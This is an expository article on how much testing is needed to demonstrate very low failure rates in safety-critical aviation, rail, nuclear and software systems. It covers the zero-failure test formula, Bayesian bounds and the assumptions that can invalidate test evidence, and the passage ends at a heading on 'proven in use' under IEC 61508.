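# Demonstrating very low failure rates: what testing can and cannot show

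## Very low failure-rate targets and what it takes to demonstrate one

A failure-rate target is an upper limit on how often a system may fail in some stated way. Regulators and engineers set such limits for aircraft, nuclear reactors, railway signals and automated vehicles. The limits are extremely low for the worst kinds of failure. A standard figure in aviation is one failure in a billion hours of operation. Reliability engineering developed around parts that break or wear out. An engineer can test a batch of valves, see how long they last, and work out how often a machine full of them will fail. Failure rates are harder to predict for software and other complex designs, because these fail through design mistakes, and no handbook lists how often a given mistake will cause a failure. The direct way to measure the rate is to run the system and count the failures, but a billion hours on a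 single test rig would take more than 100,000 years.

### Kinds of target

Every target needs a unit of exposure. For systems that work continuously, such as flight controls, the usual measure is a failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per hour, or per mile for a car. Other systems sit idle until something else goes wrong. A reactor protection system, which shuts down a nuclear reactor when conditions become dangerous, may wait for months, and those idle hours give little evidence of whether it will work. Its target is a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed.

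In the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ties the permitted rate to how bad the outcome would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance on airliner systems, gives these limits for each "failure condition", a term for a dangerous state of the aircraft, whatever combination of faults and events led to it:

| Severity | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour, on the order of |
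|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The FAA's qualitative standard for a catastrophic failure condition is that it is not expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type.

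Railway targets vary in a similar way. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives the example of a signal that might acceptably show a wrong "stop" once in 10,000 hours, which only delays a train, but a wrong "go" only once in 100 million hours. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) cites an even stricter limit of 10⁻¹² failures per hour for a processor for urban trains.

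Reliability targets for nuclear systems vary widely. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, point out that some reactor protection systems need only a 10⁻⁴ probability of failure on demand. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British power station, needed 10⁻⁷, and the one for the proposed UK EPR, a later reactor design, needed 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found the move from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ discouraging because the ability to check such claims had not improved to match.

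A per-demand failure figure can be compared with a per-hour figure only when the frequency of demands is known. The National Research Council describes a protection system that may fail once in a thousand demands and is assumed to face no more than ten demands a year. At ten demands a year, that is one failure a century on average. If demands came ten times as often, the same system would fail once a decade on average.

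### Is one in a billion an absurd number?

According to the FAA, the British aviation authority worked out the target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition around the time of Concorde's certification. The authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system faults together. Checking that the total stayed under 10⁻⁷ proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

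The inputs are rough, but the result is still reasonable when applied to a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if one of an aircraft's many critical systems fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1. This implies roughly 3,300 flying hours per aircraft per year, or nine hours a day, for a total of 100 million hours. If each aircraft had a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, the expected number of catastrophes across the same fleet would be ten. With a limit of 10⁻⁸, it would be a hundred. However, the FAA says its figures are aids to analysis, not accident-rate goals.

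The strictest nuclear figure is harder to defend this way. If a hundred reactors each need an emergency shutdown once a year for sixty years, that makes 6,000 demands. A protection system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand would be expected to fail 0.6 times, which is too often if there is no backup. At 10⁻⁷, the expected number is already 0.0006.

### Random failures and design faults

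A random hardware failure happens when a part wears out, breaks, or is damaged by its surroundings. Two copies of the part usually fail at different times, so engineers install spares. A design fault is a mistake in the specification, the design or the code, and it is present in every copy from the start.

On the Boeing 787, a single software fault could have disabled all four of the main generator control units, which control the generators on the engines. Having four units gives a lot of protection against random failures, but each one contained a software counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into a failsafe mode. If a crew had powered up all four at the same time, they would all have entered that mode together, without any part having worn out. The aircraft would then have lost all its alternating-current power "regardless of flight phase", according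 to the FAA's notice in the Federal Register (2015). Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing, and until new software was ready the FAA required airlines to switch off the aircraft's power at least every 120 days.

The two kinds of failure are not always easy to separate. On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 briefly pitched down without any command from the pilots. Airbus (2025) announced a month later that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Radiation is a random cause, but according to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, a software update had introduced the vulnerability to it. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) gives the worst case as an elevator movement violent enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits. Airbus asked for changes to around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus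 recalls around 6,000 A320s*.

### How software can have a failure probability

A program given the same inputs, stored state and timing will do the same thing every time. It either contains a fault that those conditions trigger or it does not, so it is unclear what it would mean for the program to fail with probability 10⁻⁹. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concede that taken by itself "software reliability is meaningless". They answer that a failure probability makes sense once software is in use, because its inputs come from the outside world and are unpredictable.

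The idea is easy to write down. Let F be the set of inputs on which the program fails, counting stored state and timing as part of the input. Let Q(x) be the probability that the next input in real use is x. The probability of failure on the next input is then

p = Σ Q(x), summed over every x in F.

If each input has the same probability p of causing a failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−np), the same curve as for a component that fails at random at a constant rate. Butler and Finelli give the example of a control system that reads ten inputs a second and must have no more than a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. The system reads 360,000 inputs in that time, so p can be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

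The 787's software was certain to fail after 248 days of continuous power, so the chance of a failure in service depended on how likely an airline was to leave an aircraft powered for that long.

A second source of uncertainty is that nobody knows what is in F. Littlewood and Strigini observe that if the developers knew, they would fix the fault. A probability of software failure therefore reflects uncertainty about both what will happen next and which faults remain.

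The function Q is the operational profile, which gives the frequencies with which different inputs and situations occur in real use. The same code can have a tiny p under one profile and a large one under another, so a failure rate means little without the conditions of use. The National Research Council cites the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was dependable there but failed catastrophically when engineers reused it on Ariane 5, where its assumptions about the flight no longer held. Tests can also miss failures when their conditions differ from real use. For example, engineers who restart their 787 test rig every Monday could run it for decades and never see the counter overflow.

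Some experienced practitioners still oppose assigning probabilities to design faults. According to Littlewood and Strigini, they believe that nobody can estimate these numbers, so demanding them wastes money and invites self-delusion. They would rather improve engineering practice and leave its results unquantified. The worry about self-delusion is fair, but Littlewood and Strigini seem right to reply that anyone who argues that one set of practices is better than another is arguing that it leads to fewer accidents, which is already a claim about frequencies.

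### The rate required, the rate achieved and the rate shown

The required, achieved and demonstrated failure rates are different numbers that are easily confused. The required rate comes from an analysis of the larger system, such as an aircraft or power station, and of how much risk is acceptable there. The achieved rate is the system's true failure rate under its operational profile, which may be unknown. The demonstrated rate is the lowest rate that the available evidence supports.

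Some systems have achieved very low failure rates in long service. Littlewood and Strigini collected records showing about 4 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for potentially safety-related functions in some control and monitoring systems, and less than two hours of downtime in 40 years for a family of AT&T telephone switches. A system may therefore have a very low failure rate even if that rate is hard to demonstrate. But they also complain that some industries use the label "10⁻⁹" without much thought about the evidence needed to support it, and they think a well-founded claim of "better than 10⁻⁴" would be more useful.

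A demonstrated rate always comes with a statement of how sure one can be of it. In classical statistics, this is the confidence level. With 99% confidence in a bound, a system worse than the bound would pass the test at most 1% of the time. For example, 4,600 realistic demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻³, because a system with a probability of exactly 10⁻³ would complete that many without failing only about once in a hundred tries. The confidence level describes how demanding the test was. It does not mean the claim is 99% likely to be true, because that probability also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

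Ultra-high reliability means a required failure rate so low that no feasible amount of testing could confirm it. Butler and Finelli put the threshold at 10⁻⁷ per hour, but this can only be a rule of thumb because what is feasible depends on the system and the budget. Other writers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand, but both deny having set one.

### Learned policies and cost budgets

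A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that comes from training rather than from a programmer. The neural network that steers an automated car is an example. If its developers freeze the network after training and install it in every car, every car has the same learned errors, so those errors behave like design faults.

Researchers often state the safety requirement for such a policy as a cost budget, an upper limit on the expected safety cost, usually per episode (one complete run of the task, such as a single trip). Suppose a trip with a collision costs 1 and any other trip costs 0. A budget of 0.01 then allows a collision on one trip in a hundred, so it is a limit on the failure probability. If costs vary with severity, the budget no longer sets a single limit on the failure probability, because it limits only the average cost. A hundred scrapes at a cost of 1 each use as much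 of the budget as one crash at a cost of 100.

### Before release and after

For most safety-critical systems, regulators want to know that the target is met before anyone depends on the system, but the impressive service records were all gathered after deployment. The National Research Council holds that strong evidence is generally infeasible to produce between completing a system and deploying it, so developers have to gather it during development. Trial releases can help where the stakes are low, but even then they rarely justify high confidence.

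Waiting for service experience exposes passengers, patients or neighbours to the risk while the evidence comes in. Littlewood and Strigini allow a less stringent requirement at the start of a system's life, provided that people treat it as a social and political decision about acceptable risk and don't overstate the technical evidence to justify it. Experience can also show that the original case no longer holds. If the protection system assumed to face ten demands a year starts getting far more, the National Research Council would have the operator take it out of service, or protect it by other means, until someone has redone the analysis or found enough new evidence.

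Even a full service life may not be enough to demonstrate the billion-hour target. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies 100 million hours in its 30 years. If the catastrophic failure never happens, the record supports a rate of about one in 100 million hours at best, which is ten times the target rate, and by then the aircraft are due for retirement. A fleet of 6,000 flying at the same rate would reach a billion hours in about 50 years, but the software would have to stay unchanged throughout, and the A320's fault was introduced by an update.

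## Calculating how much testing a target requires

A short calculation gives the minimum amount of testing needed to demonstrate a given target. This is a minimum because the calculation assumes the best possible result, which is no failures.

### The failure-free formula

Suppose a reactor protection system must have a probability of failure on demand below some limit p. Engineers plan to test it with n realistic demands and accept it only if it handles all of them. A system exactly at the limit gets through one demand with probability 1 − p. If the demands are independent of each other, it gets through all n with probability

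(1 − p)ⁿ.

Any system worse than the limit has a smaller chance than this. For the test to have a confidence level C, a system at the limit must pass with probability no more than 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n is about −ln(1 − C)/p. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996 and −ln(0.01) is 4.605, the engineers need about 3/p demands for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%. For p = 10⁻³, the exact formula gives 2,995 and 4,603.

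The calculation for a system that works continuously is almost the same. If the system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, it survives T hours with probability e^(−λT), and setting this equal to 1 − C gives T = −ln(1 − C)/λ. The multipliers of 1/λ are again 3.0 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

Extra confidence requires fairly little extra testing. Going from 95% to 99% makes the test about 50% longer, and 99.9% requires a test of length 6.9/p. Making the target ten times stricter always makes the test ten times as long.

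A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with a fixed chance of failure. Daniels and Tudor have called this a flawed model of running software, but Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that their examples don't meet the model's conditions.

### Hours, years and parallel units

The table applies the formula to four targets. The durations are for 95% confidence, with every unit running day and night.

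| Target, failures per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% | Failure-free hours, 99% | Time on 1 unit | Time on 100 units | Time on 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 125 days | 30 hours | 18 minutes |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3.4 years | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,420 years | 34 years | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years | 34 years |

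For a system that works on demand, the same numbers of demands replace the hours. For a car, they become miles.

If the fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies its 100 million hours without a catastrophic failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is thirty times the 10⁻⁹ target. A more typical test, 1,000 hours on a rig (about six weeks of continuous running), provides far weaker evidence. A system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the aviation limit, would pass it 99.9% of the time.

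Even ordinary reliability takes a lot of testing to demonstrate. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the example of a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours, a little over a year. Demonstrating it with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free hours, or more than five years. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) applies the same calculation to IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The least strict of its four levels for continuously operating safety functions is 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, and demonstrating that with 95% confidence takes 300,000 failure-free hours. The strictest is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which takes 300 million hours to demonstrate. The standard does not itself apply these numbers to software.

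Adding together the hours from parallel units is valid only if each unit's failure rate stays constant as it runs. One unit running for 1,000 hours is then equivalent to ten units running for 100 hours each. The Boeing 787's generator software violated this assumption because a counter overflowed after 248 days of continuous running. If engineers started 10,000 copies together and ran them for 125 days, they would see no overflow and would seem to have demonstrated a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, but all 10,000 would fail on day 248 if left running.

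### Allowing for failures during the test

A test plan can allow a few failures if the test is longer. A system with a constant failure rate λ has an average of m = λT failures in T hours, and the chance of exactly k failures is e^(−m)mᵏ/k!. If the plan allows up to r failures, the chance of passing is the sum of these terms from k = 0 to k = r. Setting the sum to 5% and solving for m gives the test length as a multiple of 1/λ. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes a table of these multipliers.

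| Failures allowed | Multiplier at 95% | Years on one unit for 10⁻⁹ per hour | Chance that a system ten times better than the target fails the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 342,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 542,000 | 8% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 719,000 | 3% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 885,000 | 1% |

The last column shows the developer's risk that a good system will fail the test. A system that only just meets its target will fail any of these tests 95% of the time, because they are designed to reject systems that are slightly worse. Even a system with a tenth of the permitted failure rate has a one-in-four chance of failing the shortest test. To have a 95% chance of passing it, a system needs a true failure rate of about 1/58 of the target. A developer aiming to demonstrate 10⁻⁹ this way would need to build a system with a failure rate close to 10⁻¹¹.

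NIST warns that short tests are unfair to suppliers for this reason, and recommends allowing as many failures as the longest acceptable test permits. In one of its examples, a factory has about 1,300 hours to check that a new tool averages 400 hours between failures. At 80% confidence, the multiplier for one allowed failure is 2.99, so the test takes about 1,200 hours and fits the time available. This advice is sensible for factory tools, but for a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, even the shortest test is unacceptably long.

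Testers have to choose the number of allowed failures in advance. Suppose they plan for none, see one, and then extend the test from 3.00 to 4.74 times 1/λ, the length required when one failure is allowed. A system exactly at the limit can now pass with either no failures in the original test or only one in the extended test, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

For safety-critical software the allowance is often of little use, because a failure usually exposes a design fault that the developers will want to fix. The fix may introduce a new fault, so Littlewood describes the conservative course as treating the repaired program as a new one. The test then starts again, and only failure-free running since the last fix counts.

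### Butler and Finelli's test times

Butler and Finelli made their calculation for a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. That is about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than the last row of the first table, and it implies a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. If n copies run at once and the testers replace any that fail, the average wait for r failures is 10¹⁰ × r/n hours. With r = 1, this comes to:

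| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These figures are the average time before a system that only just meets the target fails. The test required to demonstrate the target at 95% confidence is three times as long, even with no failures, which comes to 3.4 million years on one copy or 342 years on 10,000 copies.

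Butler and Finelli also worked out a test that limits both possible mistakes. It should reject a system with a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours only 5% of the time, and accept one with a mean of 1 billion hours only about 1% of the time. They found that the test needs three failures, which take an average of 342 years to appear on 10,000 copies of the good system. If the testers used only the first failure, they could keep to the 5% limit only by rejecting systems that failed within 513 million hours of combined running, and the worse system has a 60% chance of lasting that long. The three-failure test rejects a system only if the third failure comes within 8.18 billion hours, so the testers can stop and accept the system if they have seen two failures or fewer by then, which takes 93 years with 10,000 copies.

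Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, because fault-tolerant computers were so expensive. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini observed that faster and cheaper computers had since made very long simulated tests feasible on emulators, which are programs that imitate the real hardware. By the formula, a 10⁻⁹ target needs 3 billion hours of testing, which 342,000 emulated copies would supply in a year. But the result would depend on whether the simulated inputs were realistic and whether the test oracle, the means of deciding if each output was correct, could be trusted through all 3 billion hours.

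### Slow systems that can be tested quickly

Butler and Finelli do allow one exception. Some systems receive inputs rarely in real use but can process them quickly in a test. Let K be the number of inputs per hour in real use, t the length of the mission in hours, and P the permitted probability of failure during the mission. The system receives K × t inputs per mission, so each may cause a failure with probability of about P/(K × t). A system at that limit takes an average of K × t/P inputs to produce its first failure. If testing one input takes a time R, the average wait is

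R × K × t / P.

With R fixed at a tenth of a second, and the same target of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, the results are:

| Inputs in real use | Permitted failure probability per input | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a second | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a second | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 10⁻¹⁰ | 32 years |
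| 1 a day | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 16 days |

A failure-free test at 95% confidence again takes three times as long, so about seven weeks for the system that gets one input a month. The hourly target is the same in every row, but a system that acts only once a month needs less testing because it can be far less reliable each time it acts, as the middle column shows.

Butler and Finelli doubted that many systems could benefit. The application fixes the value of K; a flight-control system, for example, reads at least ten inputs a second. Systems that read inputs less often also tend to do more computing for each one, so R may grow as K shrinks and cancel the gain. Checking whether each answer is correct can also take longer than producing it.

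The exception is more useful for protection systems. Demonstrating a 10⁻⁴ probability of failure on demand at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 demands. At ten real demands a year, that would take 3,000 years, but if engineers can simulate a demand in a minute, they can finish in three weeks. Littlewood gives 46,000 failure-free demands as the requirement for 99% confidence in 10⁻⁴, and reports that engineers carried out such a test for the primary protection system at Sizewell B. Demonstrating the 10⁻⁹ target for the proposed UK EPR at 95% confidence would take 3 billion demands, which at a minute each would occupy a single test rig for 5,700 years.

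### The chance of surviving a further period

People who are about to depend on a system may care more about how likely it is to keep working than about how hard a test it passed. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation because it gives that probability directly. The calculation starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it using the test result.

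They consider an observer with no useful prior knowledge and represent this by giving every failure rate λ the same weight. The system then runs for t₀ hours without a failure. If its rate is λ, the chance of that happening is e^(−λt₀). Multiplying the equal prior weights by this chance, and scaling the result so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior distribution, which describes the observer's beliefs after the test:

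t₀e^(−λt₀).

If the rate is λ, the chance of surviving a further t hours is e^(−λt). The observer does not know λ, so the final step is to average this chance over the posterior distribution:

∫ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t),

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. If t equals t₀, the answer is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of lasting another 1,000.

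The same system has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight, a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000 hours, and a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion hours. The observer would need to see 900 million failure-free hours before giving the aircraft fleet a 90% chance of flying its 100 million hours without the failure.

The equal-weights prior gives a rate of a thousand failures an hour as much weight as one failure in a billion hours, which Littlewood and Strigini admit is rather unrealistic. They use it partly because a more common way of expressing ignorance, with weights proportional to 1/λ, produces probabilities that cannot be scaled to total 1 after a test with no failures. An observer with good evidence about how the developers built the system could start from a more favourable prior, but it would have to be very favourable to make much difference. Littlewood and Strigini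 show that to give the system an even chance of running for a million hours without failure after only 1,000 failure-free hours, the observer must have thought the chance was nearly that high before the test.

### Why the two approaches agree

For a failure-free test of t₀ hours, the classical and Bayesian calculations give the same bound on the failure rate. In the classical calculation, a system with failure rate x passes the test with probability e^(−xt₀). In the Bayesian calculation with equal prior weights, the probability that the true rate is above x, given that the system passed, is also e^(−xt₀). Setting either probability to 5% gives x = 3/t₀. For tests made up of separate demands, the Bayesian calculation with equal weights needs one demand fewer than the classical one.

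NIST gives a more general result for prior weights proportional to e^(−bλ), which favor lower failure rates. The Bayesian test is then b hours shorter than the classical one, as if the system had already run for b hours without failing. As b approaches zero, the weights become equal and the two tests become the same length. If engineers think there is a 50% chance that the mean time to failure is over a billion hours, b is 693 million hours. Even this optimistic prior shortens the 3-billion-hour test only to 2.3 billion hours.

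Other priors meant to express ignorance give slightly different answers. One common choice, with weights proportional to 1/√λ, gives a 95% bound of 1.9/t₀ instead of 3/t₀. Littlewood and Strigini say that the classical and Bayesian answers generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with extremely strong beliefs. Even if the required test were ten times shorter, it would still take 34,000 years.

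The agreement also explains why people often read a confidence level as the probability that a claim is true. Ladkin, for instance, describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the system has the property. This is correct with equal prior weights, but it can be badly wrong when there is reason to expect faults. Suppose one candidate system in a hundred is free of faults, and the other 99 each fail slightly more than once in a thousand demands. The good system and about five of the bad ones will complete a test of 3,000 demands without failing. The test has 95% confidence, but a system that passes it has only a one-in-six chance of meeting the target.

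## Checking whether the test evidence supports the claim

The formula that turns 3,000 failure-free demands into 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is at most 10⁻³ is valid only if the test inputs follow the operational profile, the trials are independent, and the system and its environment stay the same. The testers must also detect every failure and record all the exposure. If one of these conditions fails, the formula still gives a result that looks valid.

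Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) explain in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* why reactor protection systems come close to meeting all the conditions. Engineers can list the events that would cause a demand, such as a pump failure or a loss of coolant, and simulate each in proportion to how often it happens. The system resets after every shutdown, so it is in the same state at the start of each demand. The right answer is easy to recognise, because every simulated event should shut the reactor down. Bishop and Povyakalo put the Sizewell B test at 5,000 simulated demands in support of a failure probability of 10⁻³, far fewer than the 46,000 demands in the test that Littlewood reported.

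### Inputs that match real use

Testers often have to guess the operational profile. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) points out that new software may have no usage data, and that people use new functions in ways nobody foresaw. Adding a feature to existing software can also change how often people use its older features.

Suppose a test leaves out a kind of demand that makes up one in 10,000 demands in real use. At worst, the system fails on every such demand, which adds 10⁻⁴ to its probability of failure. This raises a bound of 10⁻³ only to 1.1 × 10⁻³, but it raises a bound of 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times weaker. More tests with the same profile would not help, because they would also leave out those demands.

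A profile with too many easy cases makes the system look better than it is, while too many difficult cases make it look worse. The second error is safe, but nobody can say by how much, and Strigini and Littlewood warn that common hunches about which cases are difficult can be misleading. An average profile can also hide a site where the system is more likely to fail. If nine plants have a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and a tenth plant has 10⁻³ because its operators run it differently, the average is only 1.9 × 10⁻⁴.

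Ladkin describes a case in which omitting one combination of inputs from the evidence invalidates the claim. Some critical software has a debug mode that lets maintenance staff inspect its internal data, and it does not do its normal job in that mode. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on. The developer knows the combination, but a customer may not, and the developer's service record leaves out maintenance sessions because they seem irrelevant. If the customer's equipment produces that combination once every thousand hours, the software will fail about that often, even if the developer has logged many millions of failure-free hours.

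Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, conclude that the past and future input distributions must be identical, not merely similar. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, also rejects any relaxation, because software has many sharp decision points where a slightly different input can produce completely different behaviour. This is a little stricter than mathematically necessary. If two distributions differ on only one demand in a million, the failure probabilities under them differ by at most one in a million. But a difference of that size is too large for a claim of 10⁻⁷, and showing that some unwanted input turns up less than once in ten million demands would take 30 million observed demands, by the same formula as before.

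An assessor can ask where the input frequencies in the test profile came from, and ask the developer to list every operating mode and what triggers it. Once the system is in use, the assessor can check its logs to see whether the profile was badly wrong. Strigini and Littlewood know of no definitive way to measure how accurate a profile is.

### Independent trials

Trials are independent if the result of one does not change the chance of failure in the next. Strigini and Littlewood give several reasons why software trials may not be independent. A failure can leave corrupted data in memory that makes the next run fail too. A computer that is overloaded now will probably still be overloaded a moment later. The inputs to a control system change gradually, so once they enter a region that causes failures, the next few are likely to be in it too.

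Dependence between test runs makes a test look larger than it is. Suppose engineers run 3,000 demands, made up of ten near-copies of each of 300 situations, and the copies always pass or fail together. The test contains only 300 independent trials, so the 95% bound is 10⁻² instead of 10⁻³. In real use, dependence makes failures come in bursts with longer gaps between them, so the system is more likely to get through a given period without failing than the formula predicts. If runs are dependent in both the test and real use, the formula can be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

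Testers usually try to keep trials independent by making each one a complete unit of use, such as a whole mission, and starting it from a fixed state. This is impractical for a telephone switch, which holds details of every call in progress. Strigini and Littlewood suggest that calls far apart in time are close enough to independent, but they want evidence for this, for example from inspecting the data each call leaves behind.

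A protection system may wait months for a real demand but get one every minute in a test that resets it between trials. Bishop and Povyakalo note that the faster test is valid only if the system's response doesn't depend on how long it has been waiting. A system with a counter like the one in the Boeing 787's generator units would not meet that condition.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe a program with a 16-bit counter that goes up by one on each run. On run 65,536 the counter wraps round to zero and the program produces a wrong answer. After 65,535 successes, the formula gives a 95% bound of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, but the next run is certain to fail. The bound is correct as a long-run average, because the program fails once in every 65,536 runs, but it is useless for predicting the next run. An assessor can look for faults like this by asking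 what data survive from one run to the next, and by repeating the same demand after different histories to see whether the result changes.

### An unchanged system in an unchanged environment

On a strict reading, any software update restarts the count, as a repair during a test does, because it can change which inputs make the program fail. The new version may be as good as the old one, or it may fail on the most common input, and the old record can't be used to tell which. Strigini and Littlewood describe restarting the count as the rule in some nuclear applications. They add that even a change to functions unrelated to safety may require a new evaluation, because it can change how often the safety functions are used.

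This limits how low a failure rate a developer can demonstrate for a regularly updated system. A fleet of 10,000 units running continuously accumulates 7.2 million hours in thirty days. If the developer releases an update every thirty days, each version runs for at most that many hours, so the best possible 95% bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, even after twenty years of service. Demonstrating 10⁻⁹ per hour between updates would take a fleet of more than four million units.

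Daniels and Tudor would keep the old data if the developer can justify why the change does not invalidate that data. This is reasonable, but the claim then depends partly on an argument about the design. Assessors can also give the old record partial credit if they estimate how likely the change was to make the system less reliable.

The released program can differ from the tested one even without an update. Testers often add code that records internal values or checks for errors, and this can slow the program enough to prevent timing faults that would occur in normal use. Strigini and Littlewood suggest leaving the extra code in the released version, or running both versions side by side and investigating any difference.

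Keeping the environment the same is harder, because nobody has a complete list of what the software depends on. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Dates can cause the same kind of problem. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have completed 35,040 failure-free hours by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. As with the 787's counter, running more copies would have given no warning.

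Hidden dependences make the test evidence look stronger than it is. An assessor can detect a changed program by checking version numbers in the test logs, but to look for hidden dependences, they have to deliberately change the clock, the load or the radio signals around the system.

### Failures that nobody notices

A test oracle can make mistakes too. Strigini and Littlewood define its coverage, c, as the probability that it flags a run that has in fact failed. If the true failure rate is λ, the testers see failures at a rate of only cλ. A test of t hours with no observed failures therefore limits cλ to 3/t at 95% confidence, which means that

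λ ≤ 3/(ct).

Suppose the oracle misses one failure in ten, so that c is 0.9. With a perfect oracle, 3 million failure-free hours would give a bound of 10⁻⁶ per hour. With this one, the bound is 1.11 × 10⁻⁶, about a tenth higher, and another 333,000 failure-free hours would bring it back to 10⁻⁶. An oracle that misses half of all failures only doubles the bound.

This works only if the oracle has the same 90% chance of catching a failure whatever its cause. Suppose instead that it checks the values of the outputs but not their timing, so it catches every wrong value and misses every late one. If late outputs made up a tenth of the failures in earlier projects, the testers could honestly report a coverage of 90%. But the failure rate is now the sum of two parts,

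λ = λ(wrong value) + λ(late),

and the test limits only the first part. A program that responded late once an hour would pass the 3-million-hour test, or a test of any other length. There is no bound on late outputs, and so there is none on the total failure rate either.

An assessor should therefore ask about each kind of failure separately. One check is to plant an example of each kind in a copy of the software and see whether the oracle detects it, although this only covers the kinds people have thought of. An oracle built from the same specification as the software will also miss any mistake in that specification. Ladkin and Littlewood add that one failure can mask another, and that masked failures also count.

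False alarms make the system look worse than it is. They also waste staff time, but Strigini and Littlewood would accept a few in return for higher coverage.

### Complete records

The formula should also count only the hours when the safety function being assessed was active. If an operating system has run for 100 million hours but the function was active for only 1% of them, the relevant exposure is 1 million hours, and the 95% bound is 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour instead of 3 × 10⁻⁸.

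Leaving out failure-free hours only makes the bound more cautious, but leaving out failures makes the system look more reliable than the full evidence shows. If a supplier has records from ten customers, one of whom saw a failure, and submits only the other nine, the result looks like a failure-free test. Some exclusions are legitimate. For example, Ladkin and Littlewood allow testers to drop runs that began in the wrong state, as long as the testers can recognise every such run. Testers should also choose the exclusion rule before they see the results.

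An assessor can compare the number of runs started with the number reported, or check the hours claimed against sales and repair records. Strigini and Littlewood recommend keeping separate counts for each software version and saving enough information to reconstruct the test cases.

### "Proven in use" under IEC 61508

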